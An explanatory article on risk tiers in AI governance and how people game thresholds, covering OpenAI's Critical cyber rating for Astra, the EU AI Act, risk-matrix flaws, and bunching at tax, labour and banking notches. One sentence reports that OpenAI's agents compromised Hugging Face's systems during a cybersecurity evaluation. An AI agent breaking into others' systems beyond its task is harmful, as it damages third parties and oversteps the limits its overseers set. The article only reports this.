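# Risk tiers in AI governance and how people behave at their boundaries

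## What are risk tiers, and what changes when a system crosses from one to the next?

A risk tier is one of a few ordered categories of risk, each with its own duties or safeguards. AI companies sort their models into tiers by what the models can do. The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for, and the makers of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools) sort the individual actions an agent may take. In each case, the duties change abruptly at the boundary between tiers, even where the risk rises gradually.

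One such crossing took place in the summer of 2026. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, rates its models in several areas of danger and uses two levels, High and Critical. Its previous models, up to GPT-5.6 Sol, had been rated no higher than High in cybersecurity. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had yet to release. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it definitively rated the model Critical, after benchmarks and expert-led trials showed that, with the right tools and access, Astra needed no step-by-step human guidance to discover new flaws in a wide range of hardened systems and work out how to attack them. Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

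The rating mostly changed when OpenAI must have safeguards in place. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at High needs security controls during development and robust safeguards against severe harm before deployment. A model at Critical needs those safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. One of the new duties is monitoring, which OpenAI requires for all reinforcement-learning training and all evaluations involving tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. From August 7 it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of such monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks that summer, but the pause is harder to attribute to the rating because it followed a separate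 incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while running a cybersecurity evaluation.

### The parts of a tier scheme

Any tier scheme has four parts: a quantity of concern, thresholds, a procedure that assigns a case to a tier, and triggers. OpenAI's framework has all four in one document.

The quantity of concern is what the scheme is meant to limit. For OpenAI it is severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Nobody can measure that harm in advance, so the company instead measures a model's capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

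A threshold is the line between two tiers. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. It reaches Critical if it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Neither threshold is numerical, so someone has to judge whether test results show exploits for "many" systems, or whether a target counts as hardened.

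This is why the third part, the procedure, is important. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

The trigger is the duty that applies once a system has crossed into a tier. The April 2025 version of the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. How strict this requirement is depends on when a model counts as having reached Critical and when safeguards count as specified. In August 2026, OpenAI had not yet ruled out that Astra had reached Critical. It paused the Astra work that fell short of its new security controls and let the rest continue.

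A model can be in different tiers for different risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement.

Tiers form an ordinal scale, which ranks levels of risk but doesn't measure the distance between them. Critical is worse than High, but the scheme doesn't specify how much worse, or whether the step from High to Critical is as large as the step up to High. OpenAI defines the two by kind. High capabilities significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capabilities open an unprecedented new route.

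Arithmetic on such levels therefore gives arbitrary results. Suppose a scheme numbers its three levels 1, 2 and 3. A company with one model at the bottom and one at the top then has the same average, 2, as a company with two models in the middle. Numbering the levels 1, 2 and 100 preserves the order just as well, but the averages become 50.5 and 2. A label also doesn't stand for the same amount of danger across areas. High in biology and chemistry means meaningful help to a novice in creating a known weapon, while High in self-improvement means an effect like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

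### Models, uses and actions

Companies assign capability levels to their own models based on what the models could do without safeguards, and they promise to put a set of safeguards in place for each level. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted such a policy in September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then commitments (Anthropic, 2026). If a model exceeded a certain capability, a stricter set of safeguards applied, and each set was numbered as an "AI Safety Level". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines Critical Capability Levels, each the minimal set of capabilities with which a model could cause severe harm, and below some of them Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but less than severe. These schemes began as voluntary promises, but the law has started to cover them. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document that matches its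 practices to California's statute on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

Legislators defined the AI Act's four risk classes in advance. The provider of a system works out which class applies, and authorities can dispute the answer. According to the German chamber of commerce DIHK, the class depends mainly on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider declares for it. In the Council of the EU's examples, the Act bans social scoring and "nudifier" apps, sets strict requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment and granting loans, requires chatbot providers to be transparent with users, and places no requirements on spam filters. The European Commission says that the vast majority of AI systems in the EU fall into this last class. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Risk levels* that general-purpose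 models, such as the GPT models underneath ChatGPT, fall outside the four classes and have their own rules.

Permission tiers for agents work on a much smaller scale. The maker of an agent, or the customer who sets it up, decides which actions the agent may take alone, which need approval and which it may never take. Software applies these rules each time the agent acts. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra works partly in this way. If the monitor pauses a task in Codex, the company's coding agent, the user may be able to review the action before the agent continues. OpenAI offers no such review to developers who use the same model through its API, and the task stops.

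The same system can fall into different tiers depending on whether it is sorted by capability, use or action. A spam filter built on Astra would be a minimal-risk use of a Critical model. A tool for ranking job applicants could fall into the AI Act's high-risk class even if it ran on a far weaker model, one below every threshold that any AI company has set. Each basis also leaves something out. A capability level doesn't indicate who will use the model, and a declared purpose covers only one of the things a system can do. Sorting by action can miss harm that a user causes by combining individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and tools, as OpenAI acknowledges in its threat model for Astra.

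### The case for tiers

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defends the use of tiers and argues that they should be based on expected harm, quantified where possible. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, published the memo in June 2025. It grew out of a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society.

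The main benefit of risk tiers is that a company has to decide in advance which levels of risk it regards as serious or unacceptable, and bind itself to a response. Deciding early matters because companies may avoid proper risk management when it hurts them in the market. Caputo and colleagues expect the pressure to cut corners to be worst for the most capable systems, which are also the riskiest.

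Tiers with definite thresholds also make it clear when stronger precautions apply, so a company can prepare them early. It can forecast roughly what a model will be able to do from the computing power, data and design it plans to use, and assign a provisional tier before training starts. It can then protect the model against theft from the first day and have the later safeguards ready.

Published tiers also let the public see how much risk it is accepting and what the developer does about it. Common tiers would help regulators compare developers and estimate the total risk that society takes on from all of them.

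This is expert reasoning rather than a test of tiers against an alternative, but companies have since gained relevant experience. In its February 2026 review, Anthropic credited its policy with pushing it to build better classifiers, programs that block dangerous content, because it needed them to meet its third safety level. The company is judging its own policy, but the classifiers do exist, and its account supports the argument from commitment. Clear triggers have worked less well. Anthropic found its pre-set levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished.

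In the Astra case, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical and told the public the next day, which is encouraging for visibility. Comparison between companies is still mostly a hope, because similar labels can trigger different requirements. At OpenAI, Critical requires safeguards during development. At Google, a model that reaches a Critical Capability Level for misuse needs deployment safeguards only for external release, although security measures for the model itself also apply. In that respect, Google's Critical is closer to OpenAI's High.

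Caputo and colleagues accept that measurement will stay uncertain, so they propose safety buffers. These are margins of error that deliberately favour the higher tier, so that a borderline system is not placed too low. The margins would be wider at the higher levels.

### Gaming, inflation and deflation

A system's tier determines which duties apply, so people have reason to influence where it is placed. Boundary gaming means changing a system, or only its description or measurement, so that it falls in a tier with fewer duties. Imagine a vendor of software that ranks job applicants. The vendor relabels the product as a tool for organising documents, and its customers go on ranking applicants with it. The product now looks like a minimal-risk system, but the applicants are no safer. If the vendor instead removed the ranking function, it would also avoid the high-risk duties, but the product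 would be less dangerous, which may be exactly what the legislators wanted.

Tier inflation means placing systems in a higher tier than the evidence about them supports. OpenAI's biology rating for Astra deliberately comes close to this. On one test, which covers the unwritten know-how of laboratory work and has an indicative threshold of 80%, Astra scored 63.33% after refusing many of the questions. OpenAI then counted each refusal as a correct answer to get a cautious upper bound, which raised the score to 90%. This adjustment put Astra above the threshold on three of the four tests for the High level, instead of two. OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution and acknowledged that further laboratory studies might change the conclusion. Such inflation can be sensible when missing a danger would do far more harm than adding an unnecessary safeguard.

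Tier deflation is the reverse, placing systems in a lower tier than the evidence supports or moving the line so that fewer qualify. If OpenAI had looked at the 90% and then raised the threshold to 95%, that would have been deflation. Real revisions are harder to classify. In the version history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) records a change in May 2026 to its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, made "to better track the threat model of concern". Whether that was deflation depends on whether fewer models qualify under the new wording. A year earlier, Anthropic had expanded the group of insiders that its third-level security standard need not protect against. That change made the tier's requirements easier to meet without changing the threshold or moving any model out of the tier.

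## What is lost when risk is sorted into a few levels?

Sorting risks into tiers erases the differences between cases in the same tier, even when everybody measures the risk accurately and nobody tries to influence the result. How much is lost depends on how the risks are distributed, and whether the loss matters depends on the decision someone has to make.

### Even bands and heavy tails

In the simplest case, risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a regulator divides that range into k bands of equal width and treats every case as if it lay in the middle of its band. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures the loss. An even spread over a range of width w has a variance of w²/12, so the full range has a variance of 1/12 and each band, with width 1/k, has a variance of 1/(12k²). The regulator loses the variance within the bands, which is 1/k² of the total. This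 is 25% with two bands, 11% with three and about 6% with four.

On this measure, even a crude scheme keeps most of the information, but it does worse at telling cases apart. If cases are spread evenly across k bands, two picked at random land in the same band with probability 1/k, so four bands leave a quarter of all pairs tied.

The low figure for lost variance also depends on the even spread. Many kinds of loss are heavy-tailed, meaning a few extreme cases account for much of the total. Suppose losses run from $1 million to $1 trillion, and each time the size grows tenfold, losses above that size become ten times rarer. A regulator divides them into four tiers, with cuts at $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion. Even if the regulator knows the average loss in every tier, the tiers hide about 95% of the variance. Nearly all of the hidden variance is in the top tier, where a loss of $1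 billion and a loss of $1 trillion have the same label. Two further cuts, at $10 billion and $100 billion, would reduce the hidden share to about 35%.

Some real schemes have a top tier with no upper limit. *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, 2014) examines an oil-drilling scheme whose worst category, "catastrophic", starts at $20 million. A $20 million loss gets the same score as a $50 billion loss, which is 2,500 times as large and roughly the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo blowout. OpenAI's Critical level has no upper limit either, so a model that barely meets the definition gets the same rating as one far beyond it.

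Putting different risks under one rating in this way is called range compression, and it also affects closed tiers. *Safety Risk Matrices*, a UK Ministry of Defence guide for military projects, says that risk can vary by a factor of 100 within one cell of a typical grid. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015), which studied infections from blood transfusions, found a thousandfold range within the "low" tier.

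### How a smaller risk can get the higher rating

Sorting risks into bands by a single number can give different risks the same level, but it can't rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Such a reversal is possible when a scheme bands two numbers separately and then combines the bands. The usual tool for this is a risk matrix, a grid with bands of probability along one side, bands of severity along the other, and a risk level in each cell.

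A risk matrix can give a higher rating to a hazard with a lower expected loss (probability times severity). In a matrix that splits both scales into low and high at 0.5, two high ratings make a high risk, one makes a medium risk, and two low ratings make a low risk. A hazard with a probability of 0.49 and a severity of 0.99 is rated medium, with an expected loss of 0.485, while a hazard with 0.51 on both scales is rated high, with an expected loss of only 0.26. The error can be proportionally much larger between low and medium. A hazard with 0.49 on both scales (expected loss 0.24) is rated low, while one with a probability of 0.01 and a severity of 0.51 (expected loss 0.005) is rated medium.

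Risk matrices produce errors because their cells are rectangles, while the points with the same expected loss lie on a downward-sloping curve on a graph of probability against severity. The edges of the cells always cut across these curves, so a finer grid makes the errors smaller but doesn't remove them.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly selected pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. The rest include ties and pairs that the matrix may rank wrongly. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example by Cox and colleagues that uses a matrix from an American military standard. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. The matrix rates the first as medium and the second as high, even though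 the first releases 52.5 pounds a week.

Thomas and colleagues found a complete reversal in an example whose publishers had called it typical of the drilling industry. The example covers three things that can go wrong when a well loses fluid. Its matrix scores probability and severity from 1 to 6, and users multiply the two scores.

| Outcome | Probability | Assumed loss | Expected loss | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst |
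| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe fluid losses | 40% | $3 million | $1.2 million | 20 (first) | 6 (second) |
| Well-control problem | 10% | $12.5 million | $1.25 million | 15 (second) | 8 (third) |
| Blowout | 5% | $50 million | $2.5 million | 12 (third) | 5 (first) |

When 6 is the worst score, the matrix ranks the three outcomes in the opposite order to their expected losses. Reversing the numbering moves the blowout from last place to first. Of the 30 industry papers that Thomas and colleagues reviewed, five count downwards and the rest count upwards. Thomas and colleagues assumed the $50 million figure because the top category has no upper limit, but a larger figure would make the blowout's last place even harder to defend.

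The order also depends on where the boundaries between levels fall. Thomas and colleagues made the upper limit of each probability band a fixed multiple of the limit below it, and then varied the multiple. With the same estimates, the well-control problem ranked first at a multiple of 2.15, last at 2.2 and second at 2.25. When they varied the severity bands instead, with 6 as the worst score, the order stayed the same.

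Numbered labels can add another distortion, because people tend to read equal steps between numbers as equal steps in risk. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, ran two online experiments with 2,699 participants in total. A matrix didn't always help people understand risks better than a short text did. When each category stood for a level several times higher than the last, people understood the matrix better if its labels rose in the same way (1, 5, 25 and so on) than if they ran 1, 2, 3. Better labels can therefore restore some of the lost information about how far apart the tiers are, but they can't show differences within a tier.

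### When a matrix does worse than chance

Cox's most severe criticism is that a risk matrix can be "worse than useless" for hazards whose frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that frequent ones tend to be mild and severe ones rare. In such cases, guessing at random which of two risks is larger would give better results.

Vatanpour and colleagues restate the example behind this claim, in which frequency equals a constant, z, minus severity. If z is 0.75, a hazard with a severity of 0.4 has a frequency of 0.35 and an expected loss of 0.14, and the two-by-two matrix above rates it low. A hazard with a severity of 0.2 has a frequency of 0.55 and is rated medium, even though its expected loss is only 0.11. Every medium hazard on this line has an expected loss below 0.125, and every low hazard has one of at least 0.125. If severities are spread evenly, 44% of pairs fall in different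 tiers, and the matrix ranks all of these pairs in the wrong order. Someone who follows the matrix and tosses a coin when both hazards are in the same tier will therefore be right about 28% of the time, compared with half the time for someone who tosses a coin for every pair.

Negative correlation makes this failure possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the cell boundaries must also separate the hazards in the wrong order. If z were 0.4, every hazard would fall in the low cell and the matrix would rate them all the same.

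The blood-transfusion study tested the problem on real data from Canada. It covered twelve infections, from HIV to common viruses that do little harm, and found a strong negative correlation (−0.81) between frequency and severity. The matrix still rated the larger observed risks as medium and the smaller ones as low. Vatanpour and colleagues produced a reversal only after they added four invented cases that fitted the pattern in the data. The matrix rated two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, as medium, but rated a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 as low. The researchers concluded that organisations should keep using matrices, with caution, to inform decisions but not to make them. That seems a fair reading of one small dataset that contained no high risks.

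There is little direct evidence on whether risk matrices cause harm in practice. Neither Cox nor Thomas and colleagues measured how often matrices led organisations to make worse decisions, but Thomas and colleagues knew of no published study in which matrices had improved decisions.

Cox proposed rules that would at least separate the highest tier from the lowest. Eight to Late's blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains them step by step. Every risk in the top tier must exceed every risk in the bottom tier. A small rise in probability and severity must not move a case directly from the bottom tier to the top. As far as the grid allows, equal risks must get equal ratings at the two extremes. A top cell then can't share an edge with a bottom cell, because a curve of equal risk would run through both, so the scheme needs at least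 three tiers. On a three-by-three grid, only one layout satisfies all the rules: the left column and bottom row are low, the top right corner is high, and the other three cells are medium. The medium tier mainly separates the other two, and it can still contain risks smaller than some low ones or larger than some high ones. All 30 papers in the oil-industry review broke at least one of Cox's rules.

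### Matching tiers to responses

Lost information only matters if it would have changed what somebody did. If there are only three possible responses to a risk, three tiers can be enough, however much the cases within each tier differ.

Suppose a developer can release a system as it is, add safeguards, or withhold it. Unrestricted release has an expected harm of r million dollars. Safeguards cost $10 million and prevent 80% of the harm, so the total cost with safeguards is 10 + 0.2r million dollars. Withholding the system costs $100 million and prevents all of the harm. Unrestricted release is cheapest when r is below 12.5, safeguards are cheapest between 12.5 and 450, and withholding is cheapest above 450. If the tiers are divided at 12.5 and 450, the tier alone is always enough to choose the best response. Systems with expected harms of $500 million and $500 billion fall in the same tier,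 but the developer should withhold both, so the thousandfold difference between them doesn't matter for this decision.

Safety regulators already use tiers in roughly this way. *Is there value in a 'one size fits all' approach* (Nicholls and Carroll, 2017) describes the three regions of risk used by Britain's Health and Safety Executive. Operators must reduce an unacceptable risk, and a broadly acceptable one needs no further measures. They must reduce a risk between these two until any further measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. Nicholls and Carroll point out that ties between risks do little damage in the top and bottom regions, where the response is settled, but matter in the middle, where someone still has to weigh each measure against its cost.

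The argument depends first on where the cuts are. A slightly misplaced cut adds little cost, because two responses cost almost the same near the point where the best one changes. At an expected harm of $13 million, releasing the system without safeguards costs only $0.4 million more than releasing it with them. For the same reason, little is lost when assessors disagree slightly about a case near the line. A badly misplaced cut can cost far more. If the developer had put the lower cut at $100 million, a system with an expected harm of $90 million would be released without safeguards, at a total cost of $90 million instead of $28 million. The right place for a cut also depends on the price of the response. If safeguards cost $4 million instead of $10 million, the lower cut should fall from $12.5 million to $5 million. A threshold defined only by what a model can do won't reflect that change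 unless someone revises it.

A tier can determine the response only if each case can be treated separately. Suppose a regulator has ten systems in its top tier and enough inspectors for two. The regulator has to choose among them, and the tier doesn't help because all ten have the same rating. This is why Cox concluded that organisations can't allocate resources effectively from the categories alone. Similarly, a count of low ratings doesn't show whether many small risks add up to a large one.

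Sorting risk into a few tiers also limits the number of different responses. If a developer can choose what share of a system's activity to monitor, whether 5%, 20%, 60% or something in between, three tiers can prescribe only three of those levels. This is one reason to consider continuous scores.

### One set of tiers for several decisions

These conditions become harder to meet when the same tiers are used for more than one decision. Suppose the developer in the example must also decide whether to pay for an outside audit, which is worth its price only when r exceeds 100, a point inside the middle tier. Requiring an audit for the whole tier would include systems between 12.5 and 100 that don't need one, while not requiring it would leave out systems between 100 and 450 that should have one.

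An extra cut at 100 would solve this but would add a fourth tier. In general, when several decisions depend on the same quantity, the number of tiers needed is one more than the number of distinct points where the best response for any of them changes. Two decisions with three responses each may therefore need five tiers.

Adding more risk levels can't help when the decisions depend on different things. The British regulator's limit for tolerable risk of death is 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public and 1 in 1,000 for workers. A risk of 1 in 5,000 is therefore unacceptable for a chemical plant's neighbours but potentially tolerable for its workers. Nicholls and Carroll advise against plotting the two groups on one matrix, and against mixing types of hazard that have different thresholds. The Ministry of Defence similarly recommends matrices for a first rough sort and for deciding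 how senior a manager must approve a risk, but not for checking whether a project has met a numerical safety target.

AI companies use the same capability levels for several decisions. OpenAI's High level triggers both security controls and deployment safeguards. How well a company should protect a model from theft depends on what a thief could do with it after removing every safeguard. How tightly it should restrict ordinary users depends on what they could do with the model, who they are, and how closely the company can monitor them. The two decisions may not need to change at the same level of capability. Google partly separates them, because only its deployment safeguards against misuse depend on whether it releases the model externally.

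## Why do thresholds make people stop just short of them?

Tiers would lose information even if nobody reacted to them, but people do react. Economists call a sudden jump in cost at a threshold a notch, and they have measured how people behave near notches in tax, labour law and banking, where there are far more cases than in AI.

### A model of a notch

Suppose a firm chooses how capable to make its product, and a capability of z earns it a profit of az − z²/2. Here az is revenue, and z²/2 is the cost of development, which climbs faster as z rises. The value of a differs between firms because some can earn more from capability than others. Profit is highest when z equals a, so without any rules, a firm with a = 105 builds a product with a capability of 105 and earns a²/2, or 5,512.5.

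A regulator now sets a threshold, z*, and every firm above it has to pay a fixed cost, F. A firm whose a is above z* can build what it wanted and earn a²/2 − F, or stop exactly at the threshold and earn az* − z*²/2. Stopping any lower would only lose it more money. Leaving F aside, the difference between the two profits is

a²/2 − az* + z*²/2 = (a − z*)²/2.

The firm gives up this amount by stopping short, so it stops at z* if the amount is less than F. Every firm with an a between z* and z* + √(2F) therefore ends up at z*.

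With a threshold of 100 and a fixed cost of 50, √(2F) is 10, so every firm whose preferred capability a is between 100 and 110 builds a product with a capability of exactly 100. A firm at 105 gives up 12.5 by doing this, which is less than the fixed cost of 50. A firm at 110 would give up exactly 50, so it is indifferent. A firm at 111 would give up 60.5, so it pays the fixed cost and builds the product it prefers. As a result, many firms build at exactly 100 and none build between 100 and 110.

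For the firm at 110, the cost of 50 is less than 1% of its profit, but it is enough to make the firm consider cutting capability by 9%. This is because the profit curve is almost flat near its peak, so a firm loses little by moving slightly away from it. For the same reason, making the duties cheaper shrinks the gap only slowly. If F falls by three quarters, to 12.5, the gap is still half as wide as before.

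If the cost rises gradually above the threshold, fewer firms bunch at the threshold and there is no gap above it. For example, if the regulator charges 5 for each unit of capability above 100, firms that would have built between 100 and 105 units still stop at 100, but every firm that would have built more than 105 builds 5 units less. Economists call this kind of threshold a kink.

### How researchers measure bunching

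Nobody can observe what firms would have built without the rule, so researchers estimate it from cases further from the threshold. They count the cases in narrow bands on both sides, fit a smooth curve to the bands well away from the threshold, and extend the curve across it to estimate what the distribution would have looked like without the threshold. Bunching is the excess of cases over the curve just below the threshold, and missing mass is the shortfall just above it. The method assumes this estimated distribution is smooth, which may not be true if the threshold is a round number that people favour anyway.

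Suppose there would normally be 20 firms for each unit of capability, but researchers find 200 extra firms at 100 and none between 100 and 110. The extra firms would normally fill 10 units, so √(2F) is 10 and F, the cost of the duties, is 50. Researchers can therefore work out this cost from the number of extra firms, even if no firm has published a figure.

Some people don't react to a threshold because they don't know about it or can't adjust in time. If half of the firms in the example didn't react, the pile would contain only 100 extra firms. A researcher who looked only at the pile would infer a cost of 12.5, a quarter of the true figure. But the gap would be half full, which shows that the pile would have been twice as large if every firm had reacted.

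Kleven and Waseem (2012) developed this correction in *Behavioral Responses to Notches* and applied it to the records of everyone who filed a personal income tax return in Pakistan between 2006 and 2008. Pakistan taxed a person's whole income at the rate for their bracket, so a small pay rise could leave them with less money. For example, if the rate were 10% up to 100,000 rupees and 15% above that, anyone earning between 100,000 and about 105,900 would take home less than someone earning exactly 100,000.

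Nobody should want to be in such a range, and Kleven and Waseem found many people just below the cut-offs and fewer than expected just above them. But about 90% of the wage earners in these ranges hadn't reacted to the cut-offs, and neither had 50% to 80% of the self-employed. If nothing had kept people from reacting, the bunching below the cut-offs would have been ten times as large for wage earners and two to five times as large for the self-employed. People who had filed tax returns before were less likely to be in a range where they lost money. This suggests that people learn, so a threshold that produces little bunching in its first years may produce more later.

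The Pakistani data also support the claim that the notches caused the bunching. A 2008 reform effectively replaced the notches for wage earners with kinks, and the piles and gaps at the old cut-offs disappeared. The new kinks produced no statistically significant bunching.

### Real and reporting responses

Cases can pile up just below a threshold because people produce less of what the rule measures (a real response) or because they change only the label or the measurement (a reporting response). The pile alone doesn't show which happened, since a firm that builds a product with a capability of 100 looks the same in the data as a firm that builds one with 108 but reports 100.

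Researchers can separate real changes from changes in reporting if they have a second measurement that the person doesn't control. Kleven and Waseem compared the taxable income that wage earners declared with the wages that their employers reported, and concluded that about two-thirds of the response was real. Another method is to look for thresholds where people would gain very little from a real change, so any bunching must come mostly from reporting. Waseem's thesis, *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, uses this method to study Pakistani companies, which pay tax on either profits or turnover depending on their profit rate. Many companies bunched at the profit rate where the tax changes, although they had little reason to change their actual business there, and Waseem concludes that they were hiding profits.

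Which response does more damage depends on how dangerous the product is and how well the duties work. Suppose a firm has an a of 108, the safeguards required above the threshold cost 50 and halve the harm, and relabelling the product costs 5. The table shows the sum of the firm's own costs and the harm it does to others, for a mild product that does 1 unit of harm per unit of capability and a dangerous one that does 10.

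| What the firm does | Cost to the firm | Harm, mild product | Total, mild product | Harm, dangerous product | Total, dangerous product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Builds 108, no rule | 0 | 108 | 108 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Stops at 100 | 32 | 100 | 132 | 1,000 | 1,032 |
| Builds 108, reports 100 | 5 | 108 | 113 | 1,080 | 1,085 |
| Builds 108 with safeguards | 50 | 54 | 104 | 540 | 590 |

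In both cases, society does best if the firm builds the product it wanted and installs the safeguards, but this option costs the firm the most. Stopping short makes the dangerous product somewhat safer, but much less than the safeguards would. For the mild product, stopping short is worse than having no rule, because the firm gives up 32 in profit to prevent 8 in harm. A real response is therefore harmful if what people give up is worth more than the harm they avoid, or if the safeguards would have prevented more harm.

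Relabelling never reduces harm, and it does the most damage when the product is dangerous and the safeguards would have worked well. If the safeguards were useless paperwork, though, relabelling would waste less than complying and, for the mild product, less than stopping short.

Relabelling also appeals to firms much further above the threshold. No firm with an a above 110 will cut its capability to 100, because the cut would cost more than the safeguards. But a firm at 300 would save just as much by relabelling as a firm at 108. If nobody checks, the products labelled as just within the threshold may include the most dangerous ones.

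### French firms at 50 employees

In France, many labour laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees. It must then create a works council and a health and safety committee, appoint a union representative, and report detailed information about its staff to the labour ministry. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses data on the population of French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what these duties cost.

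Firm sizes usually follow a power law, so on a graph with logarithmic scales the number of firms falls along a straight line as size increases. In France the line breaks near 50 employees, with a bulge of firms just below the threshold and a valley just above it, and then continues at a lower level. Far fewer firms have exactly 50 employees than have 49. American data show no such bulge. The line is lower above the threshold because the duties make each worker more expensive, so large firms employ fewer people than they otherwise would. From the size of this drop, Garicano and colleagues estimated that the cost of the duties is equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour.

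They put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP given how rigid French wages are, and at 1.3% if wages could fall freely. These figures depend much more on the model than the bulge does, and the model treats the duties as a tax, ignoring any value a safety committee might have for employees. Most of the loss comes from higher unemployment, because wages don't fall enough to offset the cost of the duties. Firms that stop at 49 employees add to the loss by staying smaller than they should be. Workers lose the most, while small firms gain because they pay lower wages and escape the duties.

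A French firm that stops at 49 employees really does stay smaller, but this doesn't serve the law's purpose. Legislators wanted larger firms to look after their staff better, not to employ fewer people. They used headcount only because it was a convenient way to decide which firms should have the duties.

### Fuel-economy ratings

By contrast, legislators do want to reduce fuel consumption. The American Gas Guzzler Tax is zero for a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon and $1,000 for one rated just below that, and it rises in steps to $7,700 for the least efficient cars. Fuel-economy labels also create smaller notches because they round ratings to whole numbers, so 24.5 becomes 25 and 24.4 becomes 24.

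Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found that carmakers manipulate their cars' ratings precisely enough to just qualify for better treatment under both the tax and the labels. If carmakers ignored the cut-offs, about as many cars would fall just below them as just above.

This precision does little for the environment. A car driven 12,000 miles a year uses 2.4 gallons less if its rating rises from 22.4 to 22.5, and the manufacturer saves $1,000 in tax. If the rating rises from 21.6 to 22.4, the car uses almost 20 gallons less, but the tax stays the same. A carmaker that responds to the tax will therefore focus on cars already close to a line. Even if every such improvement is real, the fuel savings will be small compared with the tax avoided.

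### Banks at the end of the year

Since the 2008 financial crisis, the largest international banks have had to hold extra capital, because their failure could damage the whole financial system. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, gives each bank a score that roughly measures its share of large banks' activity worldwide. A bank that reaches 130 counts as a global systemically important bank and must hold extra capital equal to 1% of its risk-weighted assets. The requirement rises by half a percentage point at 230, 330 and 430, and by a full point at 530. A bank with €1 trillion in risk-weighted assets must therefore hold another €5 billion in capital if its score rises from 229 to 230.

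Most of the score depends on a bank's balance sheet on the last day of its financial year. A bank can therefore lower its score by shrinking in December and growing again in January, which regulators call window-dressing.

Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2018), in *Does the G-SIB framework incentivise window-dressing behaviour?*, estimated quarterly scores for 97 euro area banks between 2014 and 2017. Scores fell by an average of 2.3 points in the last quarter of the year, and by a further 11.6 points for the eight systemically important banks. Among banks that had to report their scores, the drop was larger if the previous year's score was close to a threshold.

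In *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021) examined whether these dips changed any bank's tier. They compared the year-end scores of 166 EU banks with estimates for the quarters before and after. Without the dips, up to 13 banks would have faced stricter requirements in at least one year. Three would have joined the list of systemically important banks, and ten would have moved up a tier. The dips reduced the capital these banks had to hold by more than €31 billion in total. Several banks dipped below the same threshold year after year. Each bank's score is relative to other banks' scores, so the estimates depend on what banks outside the EU were doing. Even if those banks had also shrunk sharply in December, the dips would still have put 11 EU banks in a lower tier.

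Banks might also shrink in December for other reasons, such as taxes, other rules that use year-end figures, or lower customer demand over the holidays. The Financial Services Forum, a trade group for large American banks, has questioned whether regulators have conclusive evidence that thresholds are the cause. Its members have a stake in the dispute, because regulators have used the evidence to propose measuring banks daily.

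The strongest evidence so far comes from a Basel Committee working paper, *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024). It uses confidential data on 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions from 2010 to 2022, which includes years before the capital requirement took effect. Before the requirement, banks close to a threshold behaved much like banks further away. Afterwards, they cut their derivatives contracts at year-end significantly more than the others did. Holidays and taxes can't easily explain a difference that appeared only then and only near the thresholds.

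Naylor and colleagues attribute about half of the year-end fall in these contracts, or €30 trillion in face value, to the scoring system. This is about 5% of the world total, even though derivatives account for less than 7% of a bank's score. The results for repos, a form of short-term borrowing, were in the same direction but less robust.

The banks' behaviour doesn't fit neatly into either kind of response. They end or avoid contracts, so their accounts for 31 December are accurate. But the extra capital is meant to protect the financial system all year, and for most of the year these banks are larger than their scores indicate. The effect on safety is close to that of a false report, and clients also find it harder to trade in late December. Pliszka and Schlam, in *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, found that systemically important banks both cut their exposures at year-end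 and rebuilt them afterwards about twice as strongly as other large banks.

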